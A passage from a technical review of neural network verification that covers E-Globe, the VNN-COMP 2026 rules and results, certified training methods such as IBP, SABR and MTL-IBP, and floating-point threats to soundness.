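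All of these methods focus mainly on proving properties true. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, also search for the input with the smallest margin. They write the input of an unstable ReLU as z = p − q, require p ≥ 0, q ≥ 0 and p·q = 0, and take p as the output. These constraints describe the ReLU exactly, so any solution corresponds to a real input and gives an upper bound on the smallest margin. An input with a negative margin is a counterexample. β-CROWN supplies the lower bound, and branch and bound narrows the gap between the two.

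This gives more information than a verdict alone. If the lower limit is 0.30 and the upper limit is 0.31, the user knows almost exactly how close the network comes to violating the property. The solution also helps in choosing which neurons to split next, because it shows their states near the worst input. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the upper limits were markedly tighter than those from a standard attack. However, they call E-Globe formally incomplete because it can stop once the gap is smaller than a chosen tolerance. For example, if it stops when the margin is known only to lie between −0.001 and 0.001, the property remains undecided.

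### When the answer is guaranteed

Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with β-CROWN is complete for ReLU networks. A network has finitely many unstable neurons, and once the verifier has split them all, each case is a linear problem that β-CROWN can solve exactly. The same reasoning applies to any activation made of finitely many straight pieces.

The theorem assumes the verifier finds the best multipliers. A tool that takes a fixed number of gradient steps may stop just short of them, which can leave a case undecided if the property holds by a very small margin. The theorem also assumes unlimited time and exact arithmetic, which real tools don't use.

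With smooth activations such as tanh, the verifier can always split again, so the search may never end. The verifier can still prove a property that holds with some margin if the bounds keep tightening as the cases shrink. A property that holds with no margin may stay undecided forever, as f ≤ 2 did under input splitting.

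## What sizes of network and kinds of property has VNN-COMP reached?

A complete verifier always reaches an answer if given unlimited time, but users have minutes or hours. VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verifiers, measures how many instances the tools can solve within a time limit, either by proving the property or by finding a counterexample. The regular track in 2026 had 3,373 instances, and the winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of them, or 94%. The networks had between a few hundred and 138 million parameters (weights and biases), and the largest were not the hardest to verify.

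### The rules

A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one classifier with 100 images. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each instance. These limits can total up to six hours, though two benchmarks exceeded that in 2026. A tool gets 20 seconds for a small text classifier, 100 seconds for an image from CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), and an average of 20 minutes for the largest network.

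The organisers run every tool on Amazon cloud machines that cost the same to rent. A team can choose a machine with 64 virtual processors and no GPU, one with 32 and a newer GPU, or one with eight and an older GPU. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools used the machine with the newer GPU, and the other three used the one without a GPU.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict, whether a proof or a counterexample, and loses 150 for an incorrect one. Timeouts and "unknown" earn nothing, and there is no bonus for speed. The organisers then rescale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100, and add up each tool's scores.

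Teams also vote on the benchmarks. The regular track consists of benchmarks that at least half the teams vote for, and the extended track consists of any others with at least one vote. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks, for a maximum score of 2,400, and the extended track had six, with another 245 instances.

### The 2026 results

Ladner and colleagues report these results for the regular track:

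| Place | Tool | Score | Solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 1,028 | 963 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 878 | 898 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
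| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

α,β-CROWN also earned full marks on all six extended benchmarks.

Because every benchmark has the same weight, a few instances can have a large effect on the score. α,β-CROWN finished 65 points ahead of Vibecheck, and 39 of those points came from 14 traffic-sign instances. Counting solved instances instead gives large benchmarks more weight. The safeNLP benchmark of small text classifiers supplies 1,080 of the 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080, and 91% of the instances in the other 23 benchmarks combined.

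NeuralSAT would have finished third without its penalties for incorrect verdicts. Bright came seventh because it supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and entered only 11 benchmarks. On those 11 it scored 1,000.5, slightly more than third-placed PyRAT's 995.4. The overall ranking of Bright and PyRAT is therefore misleading for someone with an ordinary ReLU classifier.

Vibecheck reached 97% of the winner's score after two months of development. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software that a language model writes from a person's description. Vibecheck supplements its zonotopes, star sets and linear bounds with mixed-integer programming and a GPU-based branch-and-bound solver that its developers describe as "maybe new".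 It received no penalties for incorrect verdicts.

Most of these techniques had already been published, so Vibecheck's result is better evidence that a coding model can implement known methods well than that it can invent new ones. Its developers were also experts. Bak is one of the competition's general chairs, and he and Wehbe worked on nnenum, an older tool that runs without a GPU and finished eleventh.

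### Why parameter count misleads

The table shows 14 of the regular benchmarks, with the share of instances that α,β-CROWN solved:

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Input region | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, photograph classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to between one input value and all of them | 18 of 18 (100%) |
| cGAN, image generator with distance estimator | 0.5–68 million | 5 | Small ranges of distance and noise | 20 of 21 (95%) |
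| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | Whole square from −2 to 2 | 32 of 32 (100%) |
| NN4Sys, networks for computer systems | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | Intervals of inputs | 194 of 194 (100%) |
| MetaRoom, indoor object classifiers | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | Pixel ranges for tiny camera movements | 99 of 100 (99%) |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Small box around an image | 177 of 200 (88.5%) |
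| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Small box around an image | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | Boxes of radius 1 to 15 around an image | 36 of 45 (80%) |
| CORA, fully connected image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | Small box around an image | 152 of 180 (84%) |
| YOLO, object detector | Not reported | 8,112 | Small box around an image | 66 of 72 (92%) |
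| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Each input value changes by up to 1/255 | 123 of 200 (61.5%) |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | Ranges of flight conditions | 186 of 186 (100%) |
| safeNLP, text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Boxes around numerical codes for sentences | 1,080 of 1,080 (100%) |
| LSNC, drone controller with stability condition | 275 | 6 | Ring-shaped sets of flight states | 80 of 80 (100%) |

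α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16, the largest network, but solved less than two thirds of the instances for vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller.

Some of the VGG-16 instances allow only one input value to change. The network's first layer uses 3 × 3 filters in 64 channels, so one input value affects at most 576 of the layer's 3.2 million neurons. The rest keep fixed values and need no relaxation. The affected area grows in later layers, but the problem starts very small. Other instances allow all 150,528 input values to change. Ladner and colleagues don't state how large these changes are, so the 18 proofs show that verification can run on a network of this size, but not how robust the network is.

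Parameter count is also a poor guide to how much of a network is nonlinear. About 103 million of VGG-16's parameters belong to a single fully connected layer with 4,096 neurons. Extra weights add arithmetic, but the number of cases to check grows only with the number of unstable neurons.

The two-level lattice networks are an even clearer example. Each one takes the minimum within each of several groups of linear functions, then the maximum of those minimums. The largest networks have 64 linear functions of two inputs, each described by three numbers, so 192 numbers and a list of the groups define the whole network. It has up to 67 million parameters because the benchmark's designer stacked separate computation paths into one fully connected network, in which most weights are zero. With only two inputs, even sampling works well. SobolBox, which samples inputs and searches near the most extreme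 outputs, gave the right verdict on all 32 instances, though its developer acknowledges that its "holds" verdicts are not proofs.

Small networks can be hard to verify. The vision transformers have only two or three layers, but all 3,072 inputs can change, and their attention layers multiply neuron values together. The drone controller is even smaller, but only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the 68 true properties in its benchmark, and each proved all of them.

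α,β-CROWN left 208 regular instances undecided, and the organisers counted its verdict on one more as incorrect. Of the undecided instances, 200 concern the robustness of image classifiers with at least 784 inputs. They include 77 vision-transformer instances, 40 from CIFAR-100 and 22 from a benchmark of networks trained for provable robustness.

The difficulty of a problem also depends on the size of the input region, so a network with many inputs can still be easy to verify. MetaRoom's networks have 5,376 inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 99 of its 100 instances. The instances cover camera movements such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. The input region is a box bounded by the lowest and highest value of each pixel during the movement. Because pixels in the box vary independently, it contains every image the moving camera could take and many that it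 could not. A proof therefore covers the real movement, but a counterexample may be an image that no camera position produces.

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet networks are residual networks with 17 to 19 convolutional layers, in which some layers add their input to their output. (TinyImageNet contains photographs in 200 classes.) The five best tools on these benchmarks solved:

| Tool | CIFAR-100, of 200 | TinyImageNet, of 200 |
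|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 160 | 177 |
| Vibecheck | 158 | 178 |
| NeuralSAT | 137 | 136 |
| Bright | 122 | 140 |
| PyRAT | 119 | 110 |

These figures are not certified accuracies. The CIFAR-100 networks were trained with CROWN bounds, which makes them easier to verify than ordinary networks. The benchmark's designers then removed every image on which basic CROWN could prove the network robust, so the remaining instances are harder than average. They filtered TinyImageNet similarly.

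### Beyond image classification

Tools also verified properties other than keeping an image's class unchanged. The YOLO benchmark uses a simplified object detector that divides an image into 169 cells and predicts five boxes in each. The property holds if at least one of the 845 boxes still identifies the object with enough confidence after any allowed change to the image. A proof therefore shows that the detector doesn't miss the object, but doesn't rule out false detections elsewhere. α,β-CROWN proved the property for 66 of 72 instances, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT for 64 each, and PyRAT for 50.

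Collins Aerospace provided networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft component from sensor readings. In some instances, 2 to 16 readings change by 5–40% and the estimate must stay stable. In others, the estimate must move in the right direction as a reading changes, or stay within a given range under certain conditions. Seven tools solved all 62 instances.

NN4Sys contains networks that help run databases and video streaming. One type estimates how many records match a database query, and a larger input should never give a smaller estimate. Checking this requires comparing the outputs for two inputs, so the network in the benchmark includes that comparison. α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in the benchmark, Vibecheck 184 and PyRAT 163.

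Another benchmark uses networks that predict how to operate a power grid. A prediction must satisfy physical constraints that involve sines and cosines, which the competition's property language couldn't express at the time. The designers therefore added a component that computes how much the prediction violates each constraint, and the verifier checks that the violation stays below a limit. This is the same idea as adding a classifier's margins as extra outputs. α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 instances, and NeuralSAT solved 48.

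No tool proved any property in the traffic-sign benchmark, which shows a limit of current methods. α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. The benchmark's networks round weights or activations to −1 or 1 to save memory and energy, so a tiny change in a neuron's input can flip its output from −1 to 1.

Most of these properties are open-loop, meaning they concern one pass through the network. When a network steers a vehicle, its output changes the vehicle's position, which changes the network's next input. A separate competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for such closed-loop behaviour, which Sasaki describes as complementary to VNN-COMP. Some VNN-COMP benchmarks, including the drone benchmark and cersyve, approach these problems by building one step of the system's motion into the network. Cersyve's properties must hold across the system's entire bounded state space.

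### How much search adds

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered SuperSimple to see how far basic methods could go. It tries an attack and CROWN's bounds but never splits a problem into cases. It still finished ahead of four other entrants.

SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN. However, it produced only 544 proofs, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. An attack is enough to refute most of the false properties that anyone could refute, while most of the proofs needed something beyond a single round of bounds. The difference varies widely between benchmarks:

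| Benchmark | Proofs by SuperSimple | Proofs by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
| CORA | 21 | 25 |
| Shifted handwritten digits | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu | 54 | 139 |
| safeNLP | 161 | 418 |
| LinearizeNN, aircraft taxiing controllers | 14 | 59 |
| NN4Sys | 26 | 194 |
| YOLO | 8 | 66 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet | 0 | 139 |

The malware networks have up to 1.5 million parameters and about 4,000 inputs, but SuperSimple proved all but one of the properties that α,β-CROWN proved. On the taxiing controllers, it proved fewer than a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN. These controllers have only four inputs, which makes them well suited to input splitting.

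The overall comparison exaggerates the effect of search. SuperSimple had results on only 16 of the 24 regular benchmarks. On those 16, it produced about a third as many proofs as α,β-CROWN, which produced 1,607. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet exclude images that basic CROWN can verify, so SuperSimple was almost certain to do poorly on them. Excluding these two benchmarks, it produced 41% as many proofs as α,β-CROWN.

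SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, so some of its bounds may have taken too long to compute. Besides splitting, α,β-CROWN uses cutting planes and, on some networks, mixed-integer programming. The results therefore measure the combined effect of everything a leading tool adds to simple bounds, including faster hardware. To isolate the effect of splitting, the organisers would have to run α,β-CROWN on the same machine with splitting turned off.

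### How the competition has changed

VNN-COMP grew out of a 2019 workshop and held its first competition in 2020. Since 2021 it has used standard file formats for networks and properties, so that every tool can read the same instances. The organisers increased the penalty for incorrect verdicts after 2022, introduced the two tracks in 2024, and dropped the speed bonus in 2025.

The 2025 edition had 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks and ranked seven tools. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The 2026 edition introduced a more expressive property language, VNN-LIB 2.0, and stricter checks on counterexamples. The organisers also published their evaluation software, so teams can test their tools on their own servers before submitting them.

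### Who sets the tasks, and how to measure progress

König's *Automated machine learning for neural network verification* (2025) argues that VNN-COMP shows what developers can achieve with their own tools, while ordinary users are more likely to run a tool with its default settings. Developers see the benchmarks in advance and can adapt their tools to them. Kaulen and colleagues say that in 2025 participants had to commit to their settings before the final instances became public. This makes it harder to tune a tool to particular images, but developers can still tune it to the networks.

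The amount of tuning varies by tool. NNV's developers say they choose a different approach for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's say their tool needs no tuning. A high score therefore reflects both the method and its developers' knowledge of the benchmarks, and the competition does not measure the two separately.

Participants also propose many of the benchmarks. In 2026, at least 13 of the 24 regular benchmarks came from people who had also entered a tool, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped propose seven. Teams have a reason to suggest problems that suit their own methods, but they also have the expertise to know which problems are difficult.

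These seven benchmarks did not decide the 2026 result. Without them, α,β-CROWN would have scored 1,700 out of 1,700 and Vibecheck about 1,633, and PyRAT and NeuralSAT would still have come third and fourth. But removing benchmarks can't correct for bias from tasks that nobody proposed. Developers are unlikely to submit a network that their tools can't load, or one so large that every tool runs out of time.

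Scores from different years aren't comparable. Each score depends on the best tool of that year, and the maximum rose from 1,600 in 2025 to 2,400 in 2026 because there were more benchmarks. The tasks also change. The current CIFAR-100 benchmark, for example, keeps only two of its four networks from 2022. If a tool solves a larger share of the instances than before, the tool may have improved or the instances may have become easier. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding scored benchmarks designed to measure progress from year to year.

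ACAS Xu, whose original ten properties date from 2017, is probably the best existing measure of progress. Early tools needed from seconds to days for each instance, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds each, though faster hardware accounts for part of the improvement. ACAS Xu can't measure further progress by these three tools because they have already solved every instance.

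Equal rental prices don't make the hardware comparison completely fair either. König points out that a tool without a GPU can run a separate instance on every processor core, while a GPU tool usually needs the whole GPU for one instance. The competition runs instances one at a time, which can leave some cores idle. Ladner and colleagues list batch processing among their ideas for future editions.

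### Different tools solve different instances

A ranking doesn't show whether a lower-placed tool solves problems that the winner can't. König tested this on 79 classifiers from the research literature, using 100 images per network and a perturbation radius of 0.012. Each tool ran with its default settings and had an hour per instance.

To see how much the tools complemented one another, König calculated each tool's marginal contribution. If s(V) is the number of instances that at least one tool in the set V solves, the marginal contribution of tool v is

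s(V) − s(V without v).

This is the number of instances that only tool v can solve. The results for three GPU tools on ReLU networks were:

| Tool | MNIST solved, of 2,500 | Solved by no other tool | CIFAR-10 solved, of 2,500 | Solved by no other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,247 | 0 | 1,828 | 7 |
| MN-BaB | 2,103 | 18 | 1,639 | 20 |
| BaDNB | 1,188 | 8 | 2,332 | 250 |

MN-BaB combines branch and bound with multi-neuron relaxations, and BaDNB combines it with a dual method. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN solved the most instances, but its marginal contribution was zero because MN-BaB or BaDNB also solved each of them.

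The marginal contribution can therefore make a strong tool look useless. König also used the Shapley value, which is a tool's average contribution over every possible order of adding the tools to a set one at a time. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN contributes 2,247 instances if it is added first and none if it is added last. Its Shapley value is 966, the highest of the three tools.

Of the 2,364 CIFAR-10 instances that at least one tool solved, 2,262 were solved by finding a counterexample and only 102 by proof. Much of the difference between the tools on those networks must therefore come from how well they find counterexamples, so BaDNB's lead in the table is weaker evidence about proofs than it appears.

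Combining tools can help even without extra computing time. Among tools that run on a single processor core, Neurify solved 915 CIFAR-10 instances and VeriNet solved 841 when each had an hour. When König gave each tool half an hour instead, they solved 963 between them.

König's study used versions of these tools from several years ago. In 2026, α,β-CROWN left only 6% of the regular instances undecided, so a second tool could solve at most another 6%. The largest potential gain comes from ACT, which finished tenth but reported proofs of all 200 vision-transformer properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. If those verdicts are correct, the two tools together solved at least 3,241 instances, or 96%. No competitor found a counterexample to any of them, but this is weak evidence that they are correct, because the benchmark's designers had already removed images that a strong attack had succeeded on.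 ACT also returned ten incorrect verdicts on other benchmarks.

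## Can networks be trained so that cheap bounds suffice?

The methods described so far verify a network after it has been trained. Certified training includes the bounds in the training objective, so that training favors weights for which the bounds are tight. The resulting networks are much easier to prove robust, but they make more errors on ordinary images, and verifying the most accurate of them still requires branch and bound.

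### Minimising the worst loss that the bounds allow

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the network does badly on an example. The usual loss for classifiers, cross-entropy, depends on the margin m_j of the correct class over each other class j:

loss = ln(1 + Σ_j exp(−m_j))

To train a robust network, we want to minimise the largest loss over the input region, but computing it exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses the loss at an input found by an attack, which may be lower than the true maximum. Certified training computes the loss with a proved lower bound in place of each margin. Since the loss falls as the margins rise, the result is an upper bound on the true maximum.

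Suppose a two-class network has the margin m = 3 − f, where f is the output of the network in our running example on the square [−1, 1]². The true margin never falls below 1, so the two-class network is robust on that square.

| Margin used for training | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| At the centre of the square (ordinary training) | 3 | 0.05 |
| At the worst input (a perfect attack) | 1 | 0.31 |
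| Lower bound from CROWN or DeepPoly | 0 | 0.69 |
| Lower bound from intervals | −1 | 1.31 |

Giving x2 an adjustable weight w, so that z1 = x1 + w·x2 and z2 = x1 − w·x2, shows what training on the interval loss does. For any w from 0 to 1, the true worst margin is still 1, but the interval bound on it is 1 − 2w. Gradient descent therefore reduces w. Intervals prove the network robust when w is below 1/2, and they are exact at w = 0. However, the output at x1 = 0, x2 = 1 is w, so it falls from 1 to 0 as w does. If the task depended on x2, the network would do worse at it.

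*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) derives conditions on the weights that make interval bounds exact in networks of linear layers, and shows that they restrict the network strongly. With two layers, all the paths from a given input to a given output must have the same sign. In the example, the paths from x2 have weights w and −w, which cancel when both neurons are on, but interval arithmetic adds their sizes. A network that satisfies the condition can't use such cancellation, which helps explain why it loses accuracy.

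### From interval training to mixed losses

Sven Gowal and colleagues introduced training with interval bound propagation (IBP) in 2018. Their loss is

κ · (ordinary loss) + (1 − κ) · (interval loss).

Interval bounds on an untrained network can be enormous, so the method starts with κ = 1 and a radius of zero, then gradually lowers κ to 0 and raises the radius to its full value. This schedule originally took hundreds of passes through the training data. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened it with smaller initial weights and a penalty on bounds that grow too fast.

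CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN's backward substitution only for the final margins, which avoids a separate backward pass for every layer. Training usually begins with these tighter bounds and gradually replaces them with plain intervals.

Two newer methods combine intervals with attacks, as described by Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. SABR uses an attack to find a bad input and computes interval bounds only on a small box around it, whose size is a fraction τ of the full region. MTL-IBP keeps the full region but gives the interval loss less weight:

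α · (interval loss) + (1 − α) · (loss at the attacked input).

In the example with w = 1, SABR with τ = 0.1 could use a box of radius 0.1 around (0.9, 0). The interval bound on the margin there is 0.8, which gives a loss of 0.37. MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 gives a loss of 0.41. Both are close to the true worst loss of 0.31, whereas the full interval loss is 1.31. Both losses also change much less with w than the full interval loss does. On SABR's box the bound is 1 − 0.2w, so a change in w shifts the bound only a tenth as much as it would on the full region.

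SABR's loss isn't a sound upper bound on the worst-case loss because it ignores most of the region, and the MTL-IBP loss can also fall below the true maximum. This doesn't weaken the final guarantee, because a sound verifier checks the trained network on the full region, and its proof doesn't depend on the training method.

### Why do tighter bounds often train worse networks?

The example suggests that linear bounds should work better than intervals. CROWN's bound on the margin is 1 − w, so any w below 1 is enough for a proof, and the network can keep more of its dependence on x2. In practice, training with tighter bounds often gives worse results. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations, at a radius of 0.3:

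| Relaxation used in training | Tightness | Certified robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox (intervals at unstable ReLUs, with backward substitution) | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP bounds throughout training | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ, Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | 3.36 | 70.2% |

CROWN was the tightest relaxation on an ordinarily trained network, with tightness measured as the area under the curve of certified robustness against radius. But training with CROWN gave certified robustness 16.6 percentage points lower than training with intervals.

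The problem must be in the search for good weights, not in the tighter bounds themselves. Jovanović and colleagues proved that if one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, the best network for the tighter one is certified on at least as many examples. This is because the tighter relaxation, given the best weights for the looser one, certifies every example that the looser one did. hBox is provably tighter than intervals, so a perfect optimiser would do at least as well with it, but gradient descent did worse.

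Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the loss, continuity and sensitivity. CROWN's loss can jump when a weight changes slightly, because the slope of its lower line switches between 0 and 1. Take a neuron z = x + b with x between −1 and 1. If b is just below zero, CROWN chooses slope 0 and its lower bound on ReLU(z) is 0. If b is just above zero, it chooses slope 1 and the bound drops to almost −1. The derivative just before the jump is zero, so the gradient does not indicate that the bound is about to drop. The bounds of hBox and CROWN-IBP also jump, while interval bounds change continuously.

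DeepZ has no such jumps, but it is sensitive, so its loss can curve sharply under small changes in the weights. Its slope u/(u − l) is a ratio of bounds that depend on the weights, and backward substitution multiplies such ratios across layers. Interval bounds are less sensitive.

Jovanović and colleagues also tried to repair the relaxations, but improving one property often harmed another. For example, fixing CROWN's lower slope at 0 for every unstable neuron would remove the jump at b = 0 but create one at b = 1, where the neuron becomes stable and its slope must change to 1.

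*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) accepts the explanation in terms of jumps and sensitivity, and tries to fix the optimisation instead of the relaxation. It proposes smoothing the loss so that gradient methods can use tight bounds. For example, averaging over small random changes to b would turn the sudden drop at b = 0 into a slope that gradient descent could follow.

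Mao and colleagues offer an explanation based on how training changes the network. They found that every interval-based method they tested made the network's interval bounds much tighter, while methods based on other relaxations did not. The looseness of the bounds before training is therefore a poor guide to their looseness afterwards. The size of the training boxes affected the final tightness more than the robustness radius did, which fits the weaker pressure that SABR puts on w. This explanation is compatible with the one about optimisation, since interval training can both follow a smoother loss and produce a network whose interval bounds are tight.

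### When cheap bounds are enough

Kaulen and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 networks using published settings and checked them with CROWN alone, without splitting. A radius of 2/255 lets every colour value change by up to two of its 255 steps. The last column gives an upper limit on certified accuracy, because an attack succeeded on all the other images.

| Radius | Training | Standard accuracy | Certified by CROWN alone | Upper limit from attacks |
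|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Intervals | 67.35% | 53.21% | 57.50% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.26% | 53.97% | 57.82% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.66% | 46.29% | 64.06% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.04% | 50.09% | 68.76% |
| 8/255 | Intervals | 48.04% | 33.63% | 36.93% |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.83% | 33.13% | 35.68% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 51.67% | 34.47% | 38.77% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.34% | 32.33% | 38.06% |

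On the interval-trained network at 2/255, CROWN comes within about 4 percentage points of the upper limit, so its fast bounds nearly suffice. The MTL-IBP network has almost 13 points higher standard accuracy, but CROWN falls nearly 19 points short of the limit. Complete verification closes much of that gap. The original MTL-IBP network, trained with the same settings, had a reported certified accuracy of 63.24%. SABR and MTL-IBP thus recover accuracy by putting less emphasis on tight bounds during training, but verification then takes more computation.

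The verification times in Kaulen and colleagues' study show the same trade-off. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, verification at 2/255 took an average of 7 seconds for interval-trained networks, 47 for MTL-IBP and 52 for SABR. At 8/255, the averages for all four methods were between 9 and 16 seconds.

### The Challenging Certified Training benchmark

Konstantin Kaulen trained six convolutional networks with MTL-IBP for VNN-COMP 2026. Ladner and colleagues report the results of running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, again with a limit of 1,000 seconds:

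| Dataset and radius | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CNN-7 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CNN-7 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CNN-7 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide CNN-7 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

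The 2,994 timeouts among these 60,000 properties can affect which network looks better. At 2/255, the wide network's certified accuracy is nearly 6 points lower than the standard one's. But if every undecided image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.61% and the standard one 72.62%, so the wide network may be the more robust of the two.

The benchmark contains 60 of these properties, ten per network, chosen to cover a range of difficulty. α,β-CROWN had taken less than 100 seconds on 24, between 100 and 1,000 seconds on 18, and had timed out on the other 18. In the competition, with an average time limit of six minutes, it solved 38, proving 27 and finding counterexamples to 11. Vibecheck solved 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple, which never splits, found 11 counterexamples but no proofs. Because the selection favours hard properties, these results are weak evidence of how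 often bounds that take little compute are enough for an average image.

### How to compare training methods

Settings such as α and τ trade standard accuracy against certified accuracy, so a single pair of accuracies for each method isn't enough to tell which is better. For example, the original MTL-IBP paper reported 80.11% standard and 63.24% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. CTBench, a later benchmark of training methods, reported lower standard accuracy (78.82%) but higher certified accuracy (64.41%) for the same method.

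Kaulen and colleagues instead compare Pareto fronts. A network is on a method's Pareto front if no other network found with that method beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other. For each method and task, they trained 300 networks with automatically chosen settings, used fast bounds to find the promising ones, and ran α,β-CROWN on some of those.

Better tuning narrowed the gap between old and new methods. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CTBench had reported 67.60% standard and 57.11% certified accuracy for CROWN-IBP, and the new search raised these to 76.33% and 60.94%. SABR and MTL-IBP were still better at this radius, with SABR generally ahead on standard accuracy and MTL-IBP slightly ahead on certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods contributed to the combined front and differed only slightly.

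The search assumes that networks with many proofs from fast bounds will also do well under complete verification. This held at 8/255, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 1. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the correlation was only 0.33, measured on ten networks, so the search may have discarded some of the best networks.

Kaulen and colleagues also chose settings on the test images, as is common, which makes the reported accuracy too optimistic. When they chose settings on a fifth of the training images instead, every front at 2/255 and almost every front at 8/255 became worse. Part of the drop may come from having fewer images to train on. Differences of less than about half a percentage point mean little, since repeated training runs with the same settings varied by up to that much.

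### The cost in accuracy

Kaulen and colleagues say that certified training generally gives far lower standard accuracy than ordinary training. The loss in accuracy grows steeply with the perturbation radius. In the 2026 benchmark, the standard CNN-7 for 8/255 has a CIFAR-10 accuracy 26 percentage points lower than the one for 2/255. The 8/255 network misclassifies about 43 of every 100 test images. Of the rest, the verifier proves robustness on 35, finds adversarial examples for about 20, and leaves one or two undecided.

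Progress at this radius has been almost entirely in standard accuracy. Interval training reached 48.94% standard and 34.97% certified accuracy in 2021, compared with 57.19% and 35.49% for the 2026 network. Faster verifiers can't raise the certified figure much, because proving every timed-out image robust would add only 1.34 points. At 2/255 they could add up to 6.58 points for the standard network and 14.33 for the wide one. Kaulen and colleagues recommend that researchers focus on training networks that take little compute to verify, rather than keep extending time limits to prove a few more images robust.

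## How far can a verifier's verdict be trusted?

The certified accuracies in the previous section are only as reliable as the verifier that produced them. Soundness theorems apply to a method on paper, but the guarantee can still fail in a real system for three reasons. The verifier may contain a bug, rounding errors may invalidate a proof that assumes real-number arithmetic, or the network in use may differ from the one the verifier analysed.

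### Proofs about real numbers, networks in 32-bit arithmetic

Computers often run networks in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.000001 apart. Suppose the exact score of the correct class is 10.0000002 and that of a rival class is 10.0000001. The margin between them is positive, but both scores round to 10, and rounding errors in the many additions that produce the scores can put the rival ahead. A proof that the margin is positive would be correct for real-number arithmetic, yet the running network could still return the wrong class.

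Rounding also makes results depend on the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 in 64-bit arithmetic, which cannot represent 2^53 + 1 and rounds it down to 2^53, so the result is 0. Subtracting before adding would give 1. A network can therefore assign the same input to different classes on two machines that add the same numbers in different orders.

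Rounding occurs in both the network's calculations and the verifier's. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, NNV, CORA, nnenum and Marabou assume real arithmetic for both. The first four finished in the top six of VNN-COMP 2026. α,β-CROWN can run in 64-bit arithmetic, which makes its own rounding errors much smaller but doesn't bound them.

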